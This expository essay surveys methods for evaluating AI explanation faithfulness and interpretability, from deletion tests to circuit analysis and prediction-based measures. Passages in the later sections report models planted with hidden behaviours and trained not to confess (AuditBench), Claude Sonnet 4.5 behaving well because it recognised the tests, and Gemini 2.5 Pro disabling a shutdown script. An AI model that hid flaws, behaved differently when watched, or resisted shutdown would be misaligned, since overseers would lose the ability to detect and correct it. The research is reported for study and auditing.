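
The most common computed tests of faithfulness remove parts of the input. Suppose a heat map ranks the regions of the robot's camera image by their importance to the decision to stop. The engineer runs the image through the network and records the score for "stop". She then blanks out the regions in order, starting with the top-ranked one, and records the new score after each one. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. She can also start with a blank image and restore the regions in the same order, in which case the score should rise quickly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

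Blanking out what a map highlights can reveal that the map is misleading, even if everyone finds it sensible. If the map highlights the trolley by the wall, and the robot still stops with the trolley blanked out, the trolley probably wasn't the reason it stopped.

But the score would fall somewhat whatever the engineer removed, so she needs a comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) provides one by also hiding parts of the input in random order. The forecasts got worse faster when the explanation determined the order, and the gap between the two curves stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 across five random seeds.

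Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use the example of a line from a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A language model gives it a score of 0.78 for being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words left, the score is 0.72, so they preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. Basu and Chakraborty then compare the explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of words. If it preserves more of the signal than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

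Deletion has a serious flaw, which is that "gorgeous seductive" is not a sentence. The model learned from ordinary text, and nobody knows how much of any change in its score comes from the missing information and how much from the strangeness of what is left. The same goes for a corridor with a grey square in the middle. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the test with random words from other reviews in the gaps, after filtering out words that would give the answer away:

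| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Signal preserved | 79% | 39% |
| Win rate against random selections | 92% | 68% |

The replacement text is hardly natural either, but it is the same length as the original. Both columns use the same explanation and model, and differ only in the method of removal.

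Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions on seven fairly small language models and four tasks, using explanations based on attention, the weights with which a model combines words. In 5 of the 28 combinations, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5%, and this agreement is much better evidence of faithfulness than either number alone. On long film reviews, most models had higher win rates with replacement than with deletion.

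The comparison with random selections mattered just as much. In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the explanation did worse than random words. These tests also covered explanations based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word. Basu and Chakraborty also compared their verdicts on the step-by-step reasoning of ten larger models with those of ERASER, an older benchmark that reports raw scores. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive. In one case, removing the supposedly important steps produced a seemingly excellent raw score of 0.95, but the selection beat only 19% of random ones.

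In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared fillers for testing models that read forms, receipts and other documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the input at random with each filler and measured how much the model's performance fell. They reasoned that all the fillers remove information, so any extra damage probably comes from strangeness, and they chose the least damaging filler. The best filler was different for the text, the positions of words and the image of the page. This rule is reasonable, although a filler might also do little damage because it leaves some of the information in place.

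### Nudging the input and scrambling the model

Rosenfeld's S varies the data behind the explanation. Other stability tests keep the model fixed and change the input very slightly. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation that these small input changes produce. Selbæk and Hammer use 20 input changes per case. *XAI-Units* (2025) treats max-sensitivity as a measure of robustness, separate from faithfulness.

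An engineer would be right to distrust a heat map that jumped from the floor to the ceiling when one pixel changed, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A robot that displayed "Person ahead" at every stop would have a perfect stability score, whatever the reason it stopped. And if a robot is about to stop, a slight change in the light may change its decision, so a faithful explanation should change too. In tests by Saifullah and colleagues, attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a model's layers, was the most stable of 13 explanation methods but not among the four most faithful.

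Randomisation checks alter the model instead. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes the usual form, in which the researcher adds random noise to the network's layers and generates a new heat map for the same image. The damaged network no longer responds to glare as it did, so the map should change. If the map barely changes, it probably shows features of the image, such as edges, rather than what the network learned.

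In another version, the researcher shuffles the labels in the training data so that there is nothing real to learn, trains a new model and compares the two sets of explanations. Similarity between them is worrying because it means the explanation would have looked the same whatever the model had learned. Rosenfeld mistakenly reverses this, writing that a lack of similarity makes the explanations worthless.

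Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a method works, although failing them is a good reason to reject it. A meaningless pattern made by jumbling the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights did.

### Whether the scores agree

The robot with two pairs of triggers showed that two tests can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues put numbers on the conflict with a model that has four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different weights, and each wins on one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare:

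| Weights on the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The top explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. Its two highest-ranked features do very little without the others, and the model's score is 1 when only those two are present.

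The same problem affects loan applicants. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons that a lender gives for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to a risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

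To see how often metrics disagree, Saifullah and colleagues scored 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics, using four models and eight datasets, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two metrics ranked the methods identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of them. Monotonicity gives an explanation a score of 1 if the output moves in only one direction during the test and 0 otherwise, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Three measures of an explanation's simplicity correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66, and a fourth hardly correlated with them.

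The five metrics agree more than one might expect, but they are not independent. All of them hide parts of the input and measure the effect on the output, and they all used the same fillers. Occlusion, the method that came out best overall, works the same way and used the same fillers, so a poor result would have been surprising.

The explanation methods that scored well also disagreed about what a model relies on. Saifullah and colleagues rate occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients as the most consistent methods. They applied all three to a model that sorts scanned documents into types such as letters and budgets. Raw attention located up to 80% of the most important features in the image of the page, while integrated gradients pointed mainly to the text. Anyone who wants to know what this model relies on still has to choose between the methods.

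One can also test a metric by damaging an explanation and checking that its score drops. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the effects in partial dependence plots, their own rebuilding score fell from 0.70 to −0.65, which is far worse than guessing the average. Complexity and sparseness, two scores that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features, rated damaged explanations above intact ones. This is less surprising given that neither calculation uses the model. Infidelity also failed when they gave it a shuffled explanation, which is more troubling because Saifullah and colleagues reached the same conclusion with very different data.

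Metrics may disagree partly because some are stricter than others. The two tests of written explanations in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* disagreed in 36% of cases for one model and 54% for another. On average, explanations passed the first test but failed the second in 104 cases, and did the reverse in 46. Changing the pass marks might remove some of this disagreement, but it can't remove all of it, because the tests disagree in both directions.

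*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which one metric's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest-ranked. It recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. The metrics need to differ because five removal tests with the same filler provide little more evidence than one.

### Cheap checks that users can't provide

Despite these faults, computed scores have advantages over user studies because they need no participants and another laboratory can repeat the calculation with the same model, data and settings. Basu and Chakraborty report that their test takes about 15 minutes per model and dataset on a single consumer graphics card, even with 50 random selections for every example. A developer can therefore test an explanation method each time the model changes, which would be impractical with a panel of nurses.

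These scores can also reveal an unfaithful explanation that people like. Basu and Chakraborty compared the words explanations picked out with the words people had marked as reasons for an answer. In each of three language models, the match with people's choices had a correlation below 0.04 with the win rate, which was too small to detect. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. An explanation that picks the words a person would pick was therefore not detectably more likely to be faithful, and readers who see only the explanation cannot tell whether it is.

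### Grading the evidence in levels

None of these scores seems able to stand for the whole quality of an explanation. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose to grade the evidence for an explanation method in five tiers instead. They call the framework TRUST, after the initials of the tiers, and apply it to four methods:

| Tier | Evidence required | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
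|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, and the explanation matches it and is useful to a particular group | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts can check the output, in a familiar form and in realistic amounts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | The output is stable and means the same thing to everyone involved | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
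| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of tasks and recovers known answers in controlled settings | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Targeted prospective validation | The output leads to a new prediction, and a real-world test confirms it | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

The computed scores are part of the evidence in this scheme. A removal test provides evidence at tier 1 and a stability test at tier 3, but a high score on either cannot make up for a lack of evidence at tier 5. The scheme avoids the problem with Rosenfeld and Richardson's formula because it doesn't require multiplying the grades together.

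The method with the best grades is iterative random forests (iRF), which looks for features that act in combination. In a study of a heart disease, it suggested genes and pairs of genes that might be involved. The researchers mixed these suggestions with lower-ranked and random ones, and heart specialists reviewed them without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five that the researchers tested. CD-T, which traces the workings of a language model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, has not led to any such experiment. Sanchez and Yu add that its output describes the flow of computation and not medical reasoning, so doctors may not know how to interpret it.

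Sanchez and Yu give no cut-offs for "partial" and "robust", so two assessors could easily grade the same method differently. Yu co-authored all four methods, and the one graded highest, iRF, inspired the framework. An independent panel would need to repeat the grading before anyone relied on it.

A method can also do better at a higher tier than at the ones below it. GCT, which turns models of brain activity into hypotheses about what brain regions respond to, is robust at tier 5 but only partial at the four lower tiers. One of its weaknesses is that a language model writes the hypotheses and may distort what the brain model learned. Experiments with people in brain scanners can still confirm a distorted hypothesis, because they test whether it is true of the brain, not whether it matches the model. The hospital robot is a simpler case because the explanation describes the robot itself. If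 the engineer thinks glare causes the stops, she can lay matting over the shiny floor and see whether they end.

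## Testing methods that read the inside of a neural network

If the robot no longer halts after the engineer lays the matting, she knows that glare was the cause. She still doesn't know how the network turned a bright patch of floor into a decision to brake, or what else could set off the same process. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by identifying the network's circuits and its features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as glare.

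*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of a language model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The model should predict C next, because C followed B last time. Researchers studied a small model made only of attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and found two kinds of head that make this prediction together. The first kind copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. The second kind, called an induction head, uses the latest B to locate the position that holds this information, and makes the item there, C, the likely next item.

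This account is easy to follow, but so was "Person ahead". Researchers have three main ways to check whether such an account is true.

### Intervening, planting and comparing

Researchers can test an explanation of a component by changing the component and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy the component's activity from one run into the other. For example, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence by naming Mary as the person who gets the drink. Researchers had described head 9 in layer 9 as a "name mover", which copies the right name to the end of the sentence. If so, disabling it should make the right name less likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that reported a drop of 0.08 to 0.16 in the name's probability.

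That result shows that the head matters, but it doesn't show that the label is right, because a head that made every name more likely would produce a similar fall. A stronger test is to run the circuit alone to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and to remove it to see whether it is necessary. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Even a circuit that passes may not be the only one, as the two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 showed.

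Researchers can get the ground truth that intervention lacks by planting a mechanism in advance. The engineer could build a tiny network by hand in which one unit responds to a shiny floor, another to a weak echo, and a third applies the brakes only when both are active. An interpretability tool passes if it recovers those three roles without access to the design. But a hand-built network is much tidier than a trained one, so researchers often plant a behaviour instead, for example by training a language model to flatter its users. They then know the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. Training a small network on a known task has the same limitation. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR and found thousands of explanations of how the networks did it.

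Researchers can also compare a tool's findings with a published human analysis. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) lists ten such replication tasks, including finding the circuit that picks the largest number in a list. A tool used to examine the name mover head passes if its output also shows that the head copies the recipient's name. This method works on ordinary trained networks, but researchers have to assume that the human analysis is correct.

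### An automated researcher that seemed to match the experts

Haklay and colleagues examined this last approach by building an agent to do the work of a circuit researcher. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It receives 20 example prompts and a list of components that earlier researchers had placed in the circuit, so it only has to work out what each component does. It can inspect which words a head attends to, identify the words that a component's activity makes more likely, and patch activity from one prompt into another.

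In each round, the agent studies the latest results, writes several hypotheses and designs experiments to decide between them. It also writes its own prompts. For example, after the name mover picked out recipients in sentences about giving, the agent tried sentences about talking and listening, then one about a company and its client. Once it has described every component, Claude groups the ones with similar roles.

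Haklay and colleagues took six circuits that human researchers had already analysed:

| What the model must do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Name the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Predict the letters of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
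| Name the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

A second language model, GPT-5, judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published description. A description counted as correct if it was matched to the component's published group. A separate score compared the agent's groups directly with the experts', without GPT-5.

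The agent looked competitive with the human researchers, although it rarely agreed with them completely. A much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and described each component in one go, also looked competitive. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, but this extra work did not consistently improve its scores.

The scoring was also generous. GPT-5 had to choose from the published descriptions, and the task about years had only two. In the box task, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a single group, so a system that gave every head that group's description would be correct for 62.5% of them without running any experiments.

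### Why agreement with the experts proved little

Some of the experts' answers were doubtful, so an agent could lose marks for describing a head accurately. The published analysis of Pythia-160M labels one head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box task, they tested the 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object and found several that often behaved differently.

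Memorisation of the published analysis was a bigger problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the gift circuit in GPT-2 small without letting it run experiments, it listed the published roles and named specific heads for each. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the analysis. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned during its work that it recognised the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. It also made mistakes despite remembering the answers, so an imperfect score is not evidence that a model is working from the experiments.

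Claude could also guess how a circuit works. When asked about the box circuit, it said it didn't recognise the task, but then often outlined a procedure much like the published one. The procedure is easy to guess because almost any method must find the right box, look up what is in it and copy the answer to the end. Researchers have analysed only a small number of circuits in this detail, and most perform simple tasks with few plausible solutions.

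To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the gift task before Claude received them. They mixed each result with a scrambled copy:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × scrambled.

At α = 0 Claude received the true result, and at α = 1 only noise. Scores hardly changed up to α = 0.7 but fell substantially beyond that. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores, because Claude would have remembered the circuit just as well at α = 1. Scores may have held steady up to 0.7 because Claude could extract the real pattern from the noise, or because it needed only a hint to choose among roles it already knew.

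Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping each pair of heads in five of the circuits, then checked whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, so its groups were better than chance but mostly worse than the experts'.

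An agent can't pass this test by remembering a paper unless the remembered groups really are interchangeable. However, the score depends only on the grouping. An agent that correctly grouped five name movers but described them all as detecting punctuation would score the same as one that described them correctly.

### Scores for features and circuits

Researchers have many other internal metrics, and the survey by Barez and colleagues sorts them into five dimensions. One of these, human interpretability, concerns whether people can understand and use the explanation, and needs human subjects. The other four need only the model:

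| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the method gives components the right importance | Correlation between a component's stated importance and the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | Share of inputs on which changing them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Overlap between results from different random seeds |
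| Causal validity | Whether the components cause this behaviour in particular | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |

The causal scores are simple ratios. If S is the set of components,

Necessity = 1 − (performance without S ÷ normal performance),

Sufficiency = performance with only S ÷ normal performance.

Specificity is the effect of changing S on the behaviour in question, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a chosen set of others. Suppose the engineer disables the robot's glare circuit, and the robot's tendency to brake at glare falls by 0.6 while its tendency to brake for people falls by 0.2. Specificity is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. She should not leave the circuit disabled, because the robot has become less likely to brake for people.

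These scores depend heavily on how one measures performance. In the gift task, a model that picks between two names at random is right half the time. If the intact model is always right and removing a circuit reduces it to guessing, the necessity score is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, even though the model has lost the ability. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both accuracies would give a score of 1. Barez and colleagues accept that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones and that any pass mark may be arbitrary. They also recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size, which would at least show whether 0.5 is unusual.

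One criticism of current practice is that researchers choose different metrics for different methods, report the examples that worked and leave out simple baselines. Shared benchmarks address part of this problem. MIB sets standard tasks for methods that look for circuits, and SAEBench does the same for sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each item will correspond to a recognisable concept.

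### Three standards for a claim about a mechanism

A high score on known examples does not always settle what a component means. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about mechanisms should be falsifiable (some test could prove them wrong), reproducible (other runs and other data lead to the same finding) and predictive (they imply in advance how the model will behave in new conditions). They think interpretations that met these standards could become part of model evaluation, because they could catch a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons.

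One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it must choose a gender and picks the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit any text like the training data perfectly, so repeating the analysis on such text will confirm both. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor can distinguish them, because the neuron should be active if it responds to doctors and inactive if it responds to men.

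Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against the standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a concept from internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

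None of the four methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get a "no" because there is evidence that the dictionary depends on the data used to build it. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues assigned the grades by their own judgement, and their grades for attention seem too harsh. They object that attention maps often redescribe what a model does without making a claim that could be proved false. But "this head attends to the previous token" is a claim about attention, and Haklay and colleagues showed on 150 texts that it was mostly false. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends at least as much on how the researcher states it as on the method.

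### Judging tools by what people can do with them

Sparse autoencoders also led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change how it judges its own work. The team spent much of 2024 on them, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a network's activity from a limited number of dictionary items. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much error was acceptable or what a better score would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers expected classifiers built from dictionary items to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

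The team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a change Neel Nanda presented in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety problem in future ones. A good example comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. This exposed a problem that the ordinary test had missed, although nobody fully understood the mechanism. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

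This standard also requires comparing internal tools with simpler methods. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing or shutting down took priority. When the team told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

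*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole field should adopt a similar criterion and judge research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability. The paper does not aim to discourage exploratory work.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind, plants flaws in models and measures how often an investigator finds them. It uses 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained further, in one of two ways, not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour,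 and succeeded if any was right.

With only a chat window, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the suspect model. Another language model wrote a varied batch of unfinished texts, and the suspect model continued them. Tools that read or altered internal activity were less useful. On the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. One of the five, meant to make the suspect model more honest, cut success across all the models to 22.3%.

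The score measures the tool and the investigator together, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the internal tool is at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but still failed to help, because the investigator used them too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or didn't turn them into the right guess. The tools might rank differently with a more capable investigator. The results also depended on how the model acquired the flaw. With the best tool, the investigator identified the flaw in more than 80% of the models that had learned it from documents, and in far fewer of the others.

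*AuditBench* provides definite correct answers, but for artificial flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores tools similarly, by how much better an agent predicts with them than without them. It warns that nobody knows whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally in training.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a more basic objection to proxy tasks, which is that success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss every careful liar. The team proposes to keep testing on different data and to replace a proxy that has stopped tracking the goal. That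 helps, but someone has to think of the right data, which would be much easier if they knew what the detector responds to.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to explore an odd behaviour freely until it understands it, rather than let tasks guide the research from the start. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. One reader of DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team concedes that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do.

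The more ambitious goal also gained support in October 2026. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), collected reactions that ranged from "one of the most important single days in deep learning history" to "fine", and pointed out that the two figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% were not comparable. If the estimate is right, taking whole networks apart may be more feasible than DeepMind's team had supposed. But someone still has to decide what each neuron's main function is and then check, as Haklay and colleagues did with the previous-token head, that it performs that function in texts not used to choose the label.

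## The argument for measuring interpretability from outside

To check the label on a neuron, a researcher predicts which new texts will activate it and then looks. One could also ignore the neuron and ask whether people can predict the system as a whole. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People want interpretability for what it lets them do, such as anticipate a system, catch its mistakes or work alongside it.
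2. A researcher can observe whether they manage to do these things.
3. Scores for doing them share a scale, however different the systems are inside.
4. Anyone comparing the interpretability of systems should therefore compare these scores.

If this is right, a hospital can compare a robot that runs on ten readable rules with one that runs on a neural network, even though nobody knows how to put a rule list and a heat map on the same scale. Nurses watch clips of both robots and predict what each robot will do, and the hospital counts the correct predictions.

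### How far the premises hold

Zhou and Danks support premise 1. They hold that a system's intelligibility matters only insofar as it helps or hinders people's goals, so someone who cares only about accuracy and gets it from a black box has no reason to want a more intelligible system. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly holds that opacity in medicine is a problem if it may stop a model from working on new patients or stop clinicians from making good decisions with it.

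Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people it concerns, and that explanation methods lack a clear goal until somebody works out what understanding a model means. If so, a correct prediction may be only a sign of understanding. A hospital that just wants its medicine delivered can still accept premise 1, but a scientist who wants to know how the robot's network recognises obstacles can't, because the knowledge is her goal.

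Premise 2 is easy to accept for some abilities. Molina (2026), in *What is an Intelligent System?*, lists the accuracy of users' predictions among the things an outside evaluator can measure. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers can test even a project that aims purely at understanding, by deriving a prediction from their hypothesis and checking it. The same post offers a good question for choosing a test: would success really convince you that you were closer to your goal? Suppose a hospital wants its staff to notice when the robot is about to do something dangerous. It could easily measure how often they correctly predict that the robot will turn left at the lifts, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence that they can foresee danger. Dangerous moments are rare, and the hospital can't stage many of them around patients, so the abilities people most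 want may be the hardest to observe.

Premise 3 needs more qualification. Molina points out that performance measures can only compare systems that do the same class of task. We can rank chess players by games won and financial analysts by profit earned, but we can't rank a chess player against an analyst. The same limit applies to the percentage of correct predictions, even though it has the same units for every system. If people predict a vacuum cleaner's behavior correctly 90% of the time and a car's 80% of the time, the vacuum cleaner isn't necessarily more interpretable.

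Raw percentages can mislead even when the task is the same. Say porters watch clips of two delivery robots and predict whether each will stop at the next door. They are right 95% of the time about robot A and 90% of the time about robot B. But robot A drives on in 95% of its clips, so a porter who always answered "it'll drive on" would do just as well. Robot B stops half the time. One can correct for this by asking how much of the room above guessing the porters used:

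corrected score = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy of guessing).

Robot A gets (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0 and robot B gets (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.8, so the correction reverses the ranking. Both rankings are valid, because a nurse who only wants to know when to expect a delivery will find robot A easier to work with, while the porters evidently know more about what makes robot B stop. The hospital has to decide which of these it wants before it compares the robots.

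So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one it started with. It makes sense to compare systems by how well people do, but only for a particular task, group of people and set of situations. Molina thinks a second evaluation is also necessary. In his account, outsiders can judge whether users understand an explanation, but only the developer, who knows the internal processes, can judge its faithfulness.

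### Objections in principle

The porter who frees a stalled robot with a gentle push succeeds without any explanation, but a hospital that measures only delivery times may credit the explanation screen. A comparison group solves this problem by showing how much better staff do with the screen than without it. If the hospital is evaluating the robot rather than the screen, success without an explanation counts in the robot's favour, because some machines behave so plainly that nobody needs one. However, Zhou and Danks warn that trust based only on a record of good performance can be fragile, because the user may not know whether a new case falls within the normal range.

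A persuasive but false explanation is harder to deal with. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations of deep networks are often interpretable without being faithful to how the network computes, and Molina gives the example of language models whose written reasoning reads well but doesn't match their internal logic. Such an explanation may still improve predictions. For example, a robot might slow down on brightly lit floor while its screen reads "Slowing for people". People tend to gather by the windows, so 90 of 100 test clips show either people on a bright floor or no people on a dark one. A nurse who believes the screen predicts the robot's behavior correctly in those 90 clips and wrongly in the other ten. Some of those ten show a person standing in a dim corridor while the robot approaches at full speed.

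Testers could use cases where the true and false explanations lead to different predictions. The nurse would score zero on those ten clips alone. But someone has to suspect that brightness matters before they can pick out the ten, and inspecting the robot's software may be the easiest way to form that suspicion. A wide variety of clips would also help, as long as the manufacturer hasn't tuned its messages to the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to the DeepMind team's post, calls such tuning the main risk of judging interpretability by measurable tasks. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A company that rewrote its messages until nurses' scores went up would tend to produce messages that suit the clips.

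Results may also fail to carry over to rare situations. If something happens once in 10,000 deliveries, a random sample of 300 deliveries has only about a 3% chance of including it. Nurses could predict all 300 correctly and still not know what the robot will do in the rare case. Researchers can stage or simulate unusual situations, but only the ones they think of. This weakens the external argument, because Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the demand for interpretability arises because nobody can list every situation in advance. Internal methods have the same weakness. For example, the feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

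The last objection is about duties. Zhou and Danks say there are well-established moral, and perhaps legal, requirements to explain decisions to the people they affect, and Molina notes that explainability has become a legal requirement in certain applications. The American rules on refusing credit are one example. A defender of external measures could reply that such rules exist so that people can correct mistakes, and that one can count how many mistakes they correct. That might be a good way to decide whether a law is working. But a lender that gives a false reason has broken the law even if its notices help applicants find errors. The external argument doesn't apply here, because the applicant is owed the true reason whether or not it is useful.

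### Judging a robot by its movements

Prediction tests take up volunteers' time, so roboticists also calculate how a robot's movements would look to someone watching. The calculation requires the robot's behaviour and a model of what the observer expects, but not access to the decision process or an explanation of it.

Much of the work on measuring interpretability from outside goes back to *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes two inferences that people make about a partner. If someone is pouring beans into a grinder, we infer that they want coffee. If we already know they want coffee, we expect them to pour beans into the grinder. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches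 what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Our friends would expect to find our usual scrawl in our diary, for example, so the scrawl is predictable there even though it is less legible than the careful letters we write for other people.

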